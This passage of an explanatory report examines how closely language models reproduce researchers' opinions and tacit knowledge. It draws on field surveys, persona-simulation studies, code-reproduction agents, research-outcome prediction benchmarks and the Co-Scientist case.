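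Citation counts measure the text more directly, but researchers also cite work they don't approve of. In the NLP metasurvey, 82% of respondents expected industry to produce the most-cited work of the next decade, and 74% thought private firms had too much influence. Half thought that most recent research on explainable models was on the wrong track. That research overlaps with the conference track on interpretability and analysis. Yet *From Insights to Actions* (2024) found that a paper from that track was more likely than not to have more citations than a paper from another track in the same year.

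The most detailed direct comparison comes from climate economics. The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in today's money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (2024), Moore, Drupp and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. They then asked the studies' 176 authors for their own best estimate and their guess at the average in the literature. They received 68 responses, 48 of them complete.

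The authors' best estimates averaged $142 a tonne, and they guessed that the literature averaged $60. More than four-fifths gave a best estimate above their guess for the literature. The literature's mean was actually $132, close to their own, but a small number of very high estimates pulled it up, and the median was only $39. The authors therefore greatly overestimated how far their views were from the literature's average, possibly because they were thinking of the typical paper, or of the figure of around $50 that the US government was using.

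Economists disagreed with the published literature more clearly about method. They discount future damage, counting it for less the later it comes. The average discount rate in the literature was 3.4% a year, while economists in an earlier survey favoured 2.3%. Damage of $100 a century from now counts as about $3.50 today at 3.4% and about $10.30 at 2.3%. Moore and colleagues also asked about nine additions to the standard economic model, such as tipping points in the climate. They converted the answers into probabilities that a good model should include each addition, and the averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.69. The share of published estimates that included each one ranged from 0.02 to 0.23.

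A widely held opinion can be rare in print even without a loud minority dominating the literature. A typical economics paper takes a simple standard model and changes one or two things, so that readers can see what each change does. Each change is then rare in the literature, even if most economists would include all of them. A language model that learned the usual method from these papers would learn the baseline that economists were trying to improve.

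The survey has its own weaknesses, since most of the authors didn't reply and those who thought the published figures too low may have been keener to do so. Selection within the literature may also raise the average published figure rather than lower it. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds some evidence that certain journals prefer higher estimates and that a few networks of co-authors dominate the subject.

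### Who answers surveys, and how candidly

The covariance formula applies to surveys too. If nᵢ is 1 for a researcher who responds and 0 for one who doesn't, the formula gives the share of respondents who hold the view. The error is the covariance divided by the response rate, so a low response rate makes it larger. If half of a field holds a view, and 6% of those people respond but only 4% of the others do, the survey will report 60% support. With response rates of 48% and 46%, the same two-point difference would give 51%. The PhilPapers survey's 47% response rate is therefore a good reason to trust its percentages more than those from the NLP metasurvey.

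Researchers can check for some of this bias when they know who didn't respond. Bourget and Chalmers estimated that 48% of the men and 38% of the women they invited had responded, and correcting for such differences moved the main results by less than one point. In the NLP metasurvey, 58% of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35% of members of the field's main association. This could considerably affect the apparently even split on whether text-only models can understand language, because 61% of US respondents thought they could, compared with only 31% of Europeans.

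Surveys cannot correct for how eager people are to give their views. *A&A community survey on the future of scientific publishing* (2026), which polled astronomers, notes that active authors probably responded more than occasional ones and that the written comments may over-represent vocal people. Such a survey can have the same bias as the literature it is meant to check.

Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) polled 85 of the 151 participants at a 2024 conference, and 38% thought that a cosmological constant, a form of energy whose density never changes, was the most likely cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. In the magazine's survey a year later, 24% did. The magazine had a broader readership, but new observations had also appeared between the surveys, so we can't tell from the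 two results how much physicists changed their minds.

Respondents in even a perfect sample might not answer candidly, because they are still speaking to an audience, as Gilbert and Mulkay's biochemists were. Michael and colleagues say their results reflect something between sincere belief and signalling, since people can agree with a statement to side with a camp. They also wonder why so little work uses ideas from neighbouring fields if 82% of respondents want more of it. Some respondents may have endorsed an ideal they had no plans to act on, or they may not have known how to make such work succeed. Michael and colleagues argue that the answers can still be compared with respondents' guesses, because respondents were guessing what answers others would give, whether or not those answers were sincere.

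## How closely models reproduce researchers' opinions

In the metasurveys, researchers' guesses about their colleagues' opinions were often off by 15 or 20 percentage points. People now ask language models to make the same guesses. A model is trained on far more of a field's text than any researcher could read, but each stage of training affects which opinions it repeats and how often.

### From the text to an answer

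Take a disputed question, such as whether a popular method works outside the laboratory. Suppose that 70% of the passages in the training text that answer it say yes and 30% say no. During pretraining, the model gives each possible continuation a probability and receives a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, its average penalty is

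−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

If 70% of passages say "yes" and the rest say "no", a model gets the lowest average penalty by giving "yes" a probability of 0.7. Raising that probability to 0.99 increases the average penalty to 1.39, because the model is penalized heavily on the passages that say "no". Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text.

In theory, a language model trained to predict text learns to express each opinion as often as its training text does. In practice the match is approximate, because few sentences occur twice in the same setting and the model has to generalise from similar ones. The frequencies also differ between sources such as journals and blogs, so a question worded like a journal article can get a different answer from one worded like a blog post.

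A model's training reflects how often each view appears in text, and as the last section showed, a count of pages can differ widely from a count of people. Copies distort these frequencies further. With 70 passages in favour of a view and 30 against, 40 extra copies of one sceptical post would make the split even. Developers filter out many duplicates, but a filter that looks for matching text can miss a paraphrase. The frequencies also stop changing at the training cutoff, which is why *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) describes language models as mainly retrospective.

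Post-training uses different rewards. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, worked out what happens if a model earns a reward whenever its answer matches the opinion of a user it knows nothing about. Let pᵢ be the share of people who hold opinion i, and qᵢ the probability that the model gives that opinion. The chance of a match is

U = Σpᵢqᵢ

Because the qᵢ add up to 1, U can't be larger than the largest pᵢ, and the model reaches that maximum by always giving the most common opinion. If users are split 70–30 between yes and no, a model that answers yes 70% of the time matches 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them, while one that always answers yes matches 70%.

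Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about why chatbots' answers vary so little. They apply it to language model training in general, including next-word prediction, but it doesn't fit there because the pretraining penalty pushes a model to keep the 30%. It is more plausible for post-training, where people rate whole answers, though raters may also reward an answer for describing both sides. Some narrowing is also intended. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that post-training should make answers less toxic and more accurate, which rules out many possible answers, and that the loss of variety becomes harmful when it reduces the range of views people come across.

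### Three ways to ask

Someone who wants a field's opinion from a model can ask for the model's own view, ask it to forecast a survey, or have it simulate respondents. Northeastern University's *What philosophical views do AIs take* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave several models the 2020 PhilPapers Survey to learn their own views. A model's single answer to a question can't show how philosophers are divided on it. In a forecast, the model states what percentage of people will choose each option. To simulate respondents, researchers tell the model to answer as a particular kind of person, repeat this for many personas, and count the answers.

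Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared forecasts with simulated respondents on 59 questions from a 2019 survey of Americans' economic opinions. They used three pairs of open models, each with a base model, which had only been pretrained, and a post-trained version. To simulate respondents, they generated 100 free-text answers to each question and had another model assign each answer to one of the survey's four options.

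They measured the error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the survey's. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two have no answers in common. These are the averages for Americans as a whole and six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants:

| Model pair | Forecast, base | Forecast, post-trained | Simulated, base | Simulated, post-trained |
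|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.263 | 0.458 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.278 | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.372 |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.274 | 0.427 |

Guessing that people split equally among the four options would give an error of 0.271. When simulating respondents, all three post-trained models had much larger errors than that, and the base models had about the same error. The base models clearly beat the equal split on a second measure, which penalises answers less the closer they are to the right one on the scale. Two of the three post-trained models made better forecasts than their base versions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on forecasts, had the lowest error of all, at 0.142.

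The post-trained models' simulated answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, measured by shared pairs of adjacent words. The base and post-trained versions of each model needed different prompts, but post-training is the most likely cause of such a large difference. It is unclear which part of post-training is responsible. The model may be playing a helpful assistant who is playing the respondent, or post-training may make all its output less random. People outside the leading companies also don't know whether those companies' largest models behave the same way, because the companies don't release the base versions.

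*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found the same contrast using invented distributions, where the correct shares were known exactly. A model that gives the same answer a hundred times in a row may still report a 60–40 split when asked for the percentages.

### Physicists and philosophers of science

Henne and colleagues asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science how far they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, with 30 statements about science and reality, such as "Electrons exist". Pizzochero and Dellaferrera then gave language models the same statements, using a persona for each participant. Each physicist's persona included their field, years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. The main model was GPT-3.5-turbo, which couldn't have memorised the survey results because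 OpenAI released it before they appeared.

Across the 30 statements, the personas' mean rating differed from the real mean rating by an average of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. For physicists, the gap was only 0.3 points on "Electrons exist", but 24.6 on a statement that general relativity is a tool for prediction and doesn't reveal an underlying order of nature. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano had average gaps of 8.6 and 8.5 points for physicists, so newer models did no better. The result for philosophers is less impressive because the prompts told the model which position each philosopher held in the debate.

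The spread of the ratings matched less well. On some statements the physicists' ratings were scattered fairly evenly over the whole scale, and on about twice as many they clustered at one end. The personas' ratings formed a bell shape in both cases. Their standard deviation was on average 14.7 points lower than the human one for physicists and 12.2 points lower for philosophers.

A model can match a field's average opinion exactly and still badly misrepresent the field, because an average doesn't show whether opinion is split. Suppose 60 members of a field rate a statement at 90 and the other 40 rate it at 15, for an average of 60. A model that produces 100 personas who all rate it at 60 matches that average. But none of the personas gives the same rating as any of the researchers, so the total variation distance between the two sets of ratings is 1, the worst possible score.

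The personas also favoured one side of the debate more consistently across related statements than real people did. A questionnaire that restates the same few ideas may be fairly easy to answer this way. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three language models with two simple methods that predict survey answers from similarities in the questions' wording. The language models generally did better, but the simple methods did just as well in one case where about 20% of the human answers were already known. A good score can therefore come partly from the questionnaire's structure rather than from knowledge of the people who filled it in.

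### Security professionals

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, got much worse results with staff at security operations centres, which watch organisations' networks for attacks. They used six models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Most of the six were old or small by the time the study came out in August 2026.

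In the first test, each model played six real professionals, ten times each, and answered questions about the use of AI in their work. Overall similarity between the models' answers and the professionals' was low, and in most cases zero. But the professionals also disagreed a good deal with one another, and six people are too few to represent a profession.

The second test used a published study of 20 practitioners and their views on security alarms. Each model had to produce the answers of the whole group, and the verdict depends on how one measures the match. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each set of shares with the midpoint between them, made the models look close to the practitioners. The other measure was

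χ² = Σ(Pᵢ − Qᵢ)² / Qᵢ

where Pᵢ is the model's share for option i and Qᵢ is the practitioners' share. By this measure most models were far off, because dividing by Qᵢ makes errors on rare answers count heavily. For example, suppose people split 50%, 49% and 1% among three options, and a model gives 41%, 49% and 10%. With both measures converted to scores on which 1 is perfect, as in the study, the model gets about 0.97 for Jensen-Shannon and 0.55 for chi-square. Nearly all of the chi-square penalty comes from the 1% option.

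For the third test, Giarimpampa and colleagues used the yearly surveys that the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published from 2017 to 2025, except 2020. They asked the same models, plus GPT-3.5-turbo, what percentage of practitioners would choose each option in a given year. The models' estimates matched the survey results poorly in every year, even by the more lenient Jensen-Shannon measure, and were no closer for surveys from before their training cutoffs than for later ones. SANS publishes its reports openly, so the models might have learned the older results, but their answers showed no evidence of this and didn't follow yearly changes in practitioners' answers.

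### Why the two studies disagree

Model quality is probably not the main reason for the poor results on the SANS surveys, since GPT-3.5-turbo did badly on them but came within about 8 points of the physicists' averages.

A more important difference is what each study compared. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera compared averages, and they acknowledge that a persona's answers could differ considerably from those of the person it was based on. Giarimpampa and colleagues compared individuals in one test and the share choosing each option in the other two. The model in the invented example would match the averages perfectly but get the shares wrong.

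*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared written answers from models and three experts to questions about research papers on microbes that may cause cancer. The models' long answers overlapped more with the experts' pooled answers than with any single expert's. The experts wrote concisely, so pooling their answers gave the models more points to match. A model can therefore cover most of what a group of experts would mention without reasoning like any one of them.

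The two studies also asked different kinds of questions. Philosophers have argued in print for more than a century about whether unobservable objects are real, and their arguments are a fair guide to what a physicist might say about electrons. How many security teams have automated a certain task is a fact about workplaces, which a model can't learn from arguments in books. The number changes from year to year, and practitioners often can't discuss their work because it is confidential. Many of the unwritten opinions in earlier sections, such as which methods are no longer worth using, are closer to this second kind of question.

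Neither study varied these things one at a time, so how much each contributed is a matter of judgement.

### Economists and the majority view

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) ran a much larger test with newer models. They gave 885 statements about economics to 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the answers with 45,983 responses from 179 leading economists. The economists had answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and could abstain. Gürdal and Torul instructed each model to act as an expert academic economist and had it answer each statement once.

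The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time. Individual economists chose it about 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than that. This makes the models useful for learning what most economists think.

A panel of models gives much less varied answers than a panel of economists. On average, two models gave the same answer to 69% of the statements, while two economists agreed on 39%. On the third of the statements that divided the economists most, the figures were 61% and 31%. Models from different companies agreed with one another almost as often as models from the same company, so consulting models from several companies adds little variety. The models also hardly ever chose "strongly agree", which made up 0.1% of their responses and 13.1% of the economists'.

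The models made larger errors on recent statements, but most of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the economists were. Some of the difficulty with divided questions is unavoidable, because if 41% choose one answer and 40% another, a single vote could change which is most common. But the models' stated confidence didn't make this uncertainty clear, averaging 7.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

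Gürdal and Torul also checked whether two older models' errors changed suddenly at their training cutoffs. Gemini 1.5 Pro's error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale for statements published just after its cutoff, which suggests that it had partly relied on memorized material. Claude 3 Haiku's error didn't change detectably. Together with the SANS result, this suggests that the cutoff matters for some models and questions but explains only a small part of the errors.

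All 15 models agreed more often with American economists than with European ones. Most were also up to 3 percentage points more likely to agree with Nobel laureates than with other panel members on the same statement. Gürdal and Torul attribute both patterns to the training text, where famous American economists presumably appear more often. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the models' answers and didn't examine any training text.

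### What happens to minority opinions

Li and colleagues measured how much disagreement disappears when models simulate the public. They took two questions, on abortion and unauthorised immigration, from a 2020 American election survey. They sorted its 6,475 respondents into 395 groups by sex, race, education and religion, gave each group's description to GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models, and recorded the probability each model gave each answer.

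On abortion, more than 95% of people chose the same answer in about 40% of the real groups. GPT-4's answers were that uniform in about 80% of the groups. On immigration, the figures were about 30% for the real groups and nearly 100% for GPT-4. The comparison probably understates how much disagreement GPT-4 misses, because the real groups averaged only 16 people, and a group of one is always unanimous. The smallest Llama model had about as many near-unanimous groups as the real data on abortion, but it was the least accurate model.

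More detailed personas did not solve the problem. When GPT-4 was given only a person's sex, race and education, it most often answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When the descriptions also included religion, its most common answer was that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. In a real survey, dividing the same respondents into more detailed groups does not change the overall totals.

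Grief-Albert and colleagues found that models also distort the differences between groups. The base models they tested shrank these differences to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. A post-trained model may therefore make Democrats look too similar to one another and too different from Republicans.

Both studies concern the general public, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for researchers, whose disputes are narrower and have far less survey data in the training text. Asking for a forecast may also help less with researchers. The SANS test asked for percentages and got poor results, though with older models than Claude Opus 4.6.

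Models also understate disagreement when they simulate researchers, at least in philosophy. For *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) had seven models answer the PhilPapers questions as 277 professional philosophers, using profiles that included their specialisms and where and when they got their doctorates. With answers coded from 0 for "reject" to 1 for "accept", the average variance within a question was 0.062 for the real philosophers and between 0.026 and 0.043 for the models. The models' answers also tended to show more agreement among specialists in the same area than there really is.

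Shi and Haupt tried to correct this by training a small Llama model further on philosophers' answers from the 2009 survey. Afterwards the model was better at reproducing which opinions go together, but its variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028. The study may exaggerate the gap between models and people for two reasons. Shi and Haupt used a setting that removes randomness from the models' answers. Also, the philosophers each answered only about 19 of the 100 questions, often in their own specialisms, while the models answered many more.

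In the test with 20 security practitioners, however, the models overrepresented rare answers. The prompt asked a single model to write all 20 people's answers and to represent diverse viewpoints, which may have encouraged it to vary the answers. So models don't always omit minority opinions, but a dissenter in a simulated group may be there because the prompt asked for variety.

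## What models can recover from indirect traces

A model that is bad at estimating how researchers divide on a question may still have learned things about their field that no document states. Researchers reveal what they know through what they do as well as what they state, and a model is trained on far more such evidence than any person could read. Collins and Thorne would expect a model to learn little this way, since they hold that it can copy specialists' judgements only after somebody has written them down.

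### How weak traces add up

Suppose machine-learning researchers have concluded that a popular training trick doesn't help. Nobody publishes a paper saying so, but researchers stop using the trick in new work, and one paper hedges about whether it matters. The maintainers of a widely used code library switch it off by default. A student asks about it on a forum and gets a lukewarm answer. Each of these could have another explanation. The maintainers, for example, may only have wanted their code to run faster.

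A reader can combine such traces with Bayes' rule, which is simplest here in terms of odds:

final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

Each L is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely a trace is if researchers have given up on the trick than if they haven't. A reader who starts with a 20% probability that they have given up has odds of 1 to 4. One trace with a ratio of 2 raises the probability only to 33%. Five independent traces like that multiply the odds by 32, which brings them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If all five go back to the same blog post, they provide little more evidence than one trace, so the probability should stay near 33%.

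A language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but pretraining teaches it to predict text, and learning that the trick is in decline helps it predict new papers, code and forum answers.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested whether models can combine facts from separate training documents. They fine-tuned models on the distances between named cities and a city identified only by a code number. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no fine-tuning document had named it. This inference was unreliable with smaller models and more complicated patterns. Distances are also much clearer evidence than lukewarm forum answers, so the experiment shows that models can make this kind of inference, but not how often they make it about researchers' opinions.

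### Rebuilding what methods sections omit

Machine-learning papers leave many of their traces in code. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe PaperRepro, a software agent that writes programs to reproduce such papers. They start with the decisions a programmer must make, such as how to scale the data before training. They call a decision tacit if the agent can't settle it from the paper alone but can with further resources. They use Collins's names for three kinds of tacit knowledge and assign each to a resource.

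| Kind | Collins's meaning | What PaperRepro needs to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | Somebody could write it down but hasn't | Code from papers that the target paper cites |
| Somatic | Skill held in the body | The results of running its own program |
| Collective | Judgement people acquire by living among a group | Code and test runs from many similar papers |

PaperRepro starts with the papers that the target paper cites and that have public code. A language model ranks them five times by how useful they would be, and the agent keeps the few with the best ranks, marking down any whose rank varies. The agent compares the target paper with each paper it kept and sorts the target's components into those it can copy, those it must adapt and those it must write from scratch. It then assembles a first version of the program from these components.

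The agent then runs the program, reads the error messages and scores, fixes the program and runs it again. Finally, it consults a list of common practices, which it made earlier by reproducing groups of similar papers and noting habits that recurred across a group and improved the results on other papers.

Li and colleagues tested PaperRepro on 40 papers from 2025 or later, about recommendation systems, time series and graphs. They measured the gap between the performance P of the official program and the performance P̂ of the agent's version:

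gap = |P − P̂| / max(P, P̂)

If the official program scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. A program that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for AutoReproduce, the best earlier system, which also takes code from cited papers, and about 80% for a general coding agent. All the systems used the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement came from what each system gave the model to read and do.

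Much of the improvement came from running code. Without the cycle of runs and repairs, the gap on recommendation papers rose from 10.8% to 49.6%, and without the list of common practices it rose to 36.9%. So PaperRepro shows less about inference from text than its title suggests, because the agent also runs new experiments. During repairs it compares its scores with those in the paper, so it could reach the right score through decisions the authors didn't make. Human experts who rated the code for fidelity and completeness gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10, against 6.2 for AutoReproduce, which suggests the agent recovered many, but not all, of the real decisions. Its gap was still 25% for anomaly detection papers and 20% for papers on recommendation systems that use images and text.

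The three categories no longer mean quite what Collins meant by them. The relational category is closest to his, since an author could have written down a detail that sits in a cited paper's code. Running a program and reading its error log is useful trial and error, but it has little in common with balancing on a bicycle. If a short list can convey a community's habits to a new model, Collins would probably call those habits relational too. The definition also excludes any decision that the agent couldn't recover even with every resource, which is the knowledge Collins considers most deeply tacit. The study is therefore good evidence that much of what machine-learning papers omit is relational and that related public code often contains it, but it doesn't show that a model can recover the other kinds.

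The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models also have a good deal of practical knowledge about laboratory work. Expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. The scores don't show whether o3 inferred its answers from scattered traces or read them somewhere, and a written test can't measure manual skill.

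### Predicting which ideas will work

Researchers rely on hunches about what will work when they decide what to try next, and they seldom publish these hunches. A model that can predict results it hasn't seen has recovered a substitute for them.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell which of two competing ideas from AI conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each of which included at least one idea newer than the model's training cutoff.

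The system got 29 of 45 difficult NLP pairs right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five researchers per pair got 22 right (48.9%). Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the human score to 60%. The system also got 21 of 33 pairs right when the ideas came from unpublished projects. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this last result is encouraging but weak.

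In the study, the useful traces seem to have been in the body of papers rather than in their abstracts. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 42% on a sample of 600 pairs. Adding the abstracts of related papers lowered this to 39%, while adding summaries of the full papers raised it to 53%. (Scores can fall well below 50% because Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong.) The summaries probably helped because they included small comparisons and failed variants from deep inside the papers, which abstracts rarely mention.

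The extra training worked only when it consisted of outcomes alone. When Wen and colleagues also trained the model on written reasoning, it scored 48%. They suspect that the reasoning was poor because it came from GPT-4.1 when that model was close to guessing. Nobody has managed to put into words how the successful system does the task, just as the people in Polanyi's example cannot say how they recognise a face.

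*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that even small models, with 8 billion parameters, can beat leading general models at comparing research ideas after training on past results.

Unmodified models such as o3 did no better than chance in the 2025 study, but newer ones have some of this ability without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82% of the changes. Its R², the share of variation that the predictions and the results had in common, was 0.49. In the paper's simple statistical model, picking the idea with the highest prediction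 yields √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea. All five models underestimated large effects. When a score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

*TasteVal* (2026) reports a similar result for experiments that people and models proposed. Models have closed half the gap between the error of a baseline built on the previous score and the lowest error any predictor could achieve.

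### Laboratory results are harder to predict

Models predict results in the natural sciences less accurately. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen models, the newest of which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% correctly without web search. Specialists answered about 20% correctly.

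The specialists were much better than the models at judging when their answers were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought nobody could answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they thought very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time however feasible they rated a question. They did better on the questions that specialists had called feasible, which suggests that some questions were more predictable than others but the models' ratings didn't reflect this.

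Part of the models' problem was failing to apply what they had learned. Each model had learned more than 70% of the background facts that experts listed as relevant, yet most did better when the prompt included all these facts than when it included only the ones they had not learned. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy usually fell. A model may therefore learn something from scattered documents but fail to apply it unless someone who knows what is relevant includes it in the prompt.

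*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) also found that people did better than a model given the same evidence. People correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about advances in AI, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly answered 52.5%. Many of the advances had already happened when the participants answered. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, but some may have remembered more than they realised.

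*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer models could rank experiments by their measured outcome, for example which of several additives gave a chemical reaction the highest yield. The models had up to eight hours, web access and a computer for each task. Sixteen of the 116 tasks used laboratory results that nobody had published in any form, and 12 of the 13 set-ups ranked the experiments in these tasks better than chance. On the public tasks, the best set-up had an average rank correlation of 0.48 with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. This figure may understate what models can do on ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly because GPT-6 Astra found them difficult.

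The models' rankings had a correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements. Tu and colleagues attribute this to shared rules of thumb, such as expecting an outcome to rise or fall steadily with some property of the ingredients. The models may have picked up these rules from the chemistry literature. If so, they have learned what chemists tend to expect and make the same mistakes chemists would. Testing this would require collecting chemists' own rankings.

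### Rebuilding a scholar's reasoning

In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) tried to recover how two prominent scholars of cultural heritage think, using only their published work (about 1,742 pages for one of them). Deng and Liu looked for recurring habits, including how each scholar defines a subject, what evidence each accepts and which arguments each refuses to make. To count, a habit had to appear in at least two separate texts or three separate arguments. They turned these habits into instructions for GPT-5.4, without training the model further.

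The resulting "scholar-bots" commented on a doctoral proposal, reviewed a manuscript, wrote lectures and took part in panel discussions. Three senior academics assessed the work. Every surviving report on the supervision and reviewing judged that work good enough, and no overall assessment placed either bot below Senior Lecturer in the Australian system. The assessors described one bot as better at enforcing the boundaries of concepts and the other as better at turning ideas into research designs, which Deng and Liu say matches the scholars' known strengths.

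GPT-5.4 can review a manuscript without the scholars' publications, so it is hard to tell how much of the quality came from them. Deng and Liu report that ordinary chatbots didn't reach the same standard, but this was the author's own judgement, and they don't tabulate the results. The author also wrote the proposal and the manuscript. Ten research students gave high ratings in a survey, but all of them knew the author personally.

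The assessors judged whether the bots did good academic work, not whether their answers matched the scholars' opinions. A more direct test would be to ask scholars for their views on questions they have never written about, and compare their answers with the bots'. Deng and Liu didn't ask the scholars for consent, because they wanted to show that outsiders could build such bots without it. They think the bots recovered mainly relational tacit knowledge, such as standards of argument that a scholar applies in every article but never spells out. They say the bots recovered little bodily or collective knowledge, and reproduced each scholar's public practice rather than the whole of a private mind.

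### The microbiologists' unpublished hypothesis

The best-known case of a model apparently recovering unpublished knowledge involves the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. His team studied cf-PICIs, pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to get into a new cell. The team wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs came to exist in different species of bacteria. It found that cf-PICIs can enter new hosts by using tails from different phages.

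Before publishing this, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several copies of the Gemini model propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system independently proposed the same explanation. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* says that the system returned five ranked explanations in two days, while the team had needed most of a decade, and that nobody outside the laboratory knew the result.

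Comparing Co-Scientist's two days with the team's decade is misleading, because the team spent much of the decade doing experiments, while Co-Scientist only had to propose a hypothesis. Penadés also knew which question to ask. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that the team deliberately gave the system a problem they had already explored. A scientist who doesn't yet have the answer may spend years finding a question that leads to it.

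Earlier papers also contained much of the answer. In 2023 the team published a paper showing that these elements steal phage tails to spread, and Co-Scientist received that paper. At the time the researchers believed that an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it could also pick up tails floating outside cells. Co-Scientist may have reached the right answer partly because it did not apply the same-cell limit that had held the researchers back. Penadés has said that all the pieces had already been published in different places and that the system put them together.

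So Co-Scientist didn't need access to the laboratory's private discussions, and the case fits the idea of combining traces well. It is weaker evidence that models can recover any secret a laboratory keeps, because the main clue was the laboratory's own paper, and it is a single success that Google chose to publicise. *Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion of the case, quotes Penadés as saying that the other four hypotheses also made sense, and that the team had never thought of one of them and was now working on it. If that hypothesis is right, the system will have found something missing from the field's view as well as from its papers.

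### Facts in print that nobody had connected

The information scientist Don Swanson argued in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) that the literature can imply things nobody knows, because one group publishes that A affects B, another publishes that B affects C, and neither reads the other's work.

Swanson's main example was fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. Medical papers on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous and platelets less likely to clump. Papers on Raynaud's reported that patients often had viscous blood and platelets that clumped easily. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and Swanson found no one who had suggested fish oil as a treatment. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil delayed attacks in people with Raynaud's alone, but not in those who also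 had another disease.

Researchers usually know things that their papers leave out, but in this case the papers together implied a connection that no researcher knew about. Language models are well suited to finding such connections because they are trained on both literatures. But a model that inferred the fish oil connection in 1985 would have been right about the treatment and wrong to attribute that belief to specialists. Users would need its output to distinguish whether the treatment works from whether specialists believe it does.

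A model would also need to tell researchers whether anyone had made the connection before, and it can get this wrong. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a researcher who asked GPT-6-Sol whether a question about predicting people's privacy choices had already been studied. The model answered that it largely had. When asked for a separate judgement on the same evidence, it put the probability of an earlier study at 30%. A researcher who saw only the first answer might have dropped an open question.

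### Where inference stops

Combining documents doesn't help a model recover a view that left no trace in any of them. If a document would read the same whether or not researchers had abandoned a method, its likelihood ratio is 1, and even a million such documents wouldn't change the odds. A more capable model would have the same problem. For example, a model that understood selective publication could infer that researchers never wrote up many of the null results from TESS, but it would have little evidence about which hypotheses had failed.

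Indirect traces are probably rarest for the opinions people most want to hide. A researcher who thinks a senior colleague's result is weak, but politely keeps citing it without criticism, produces the same text as one who believes it.

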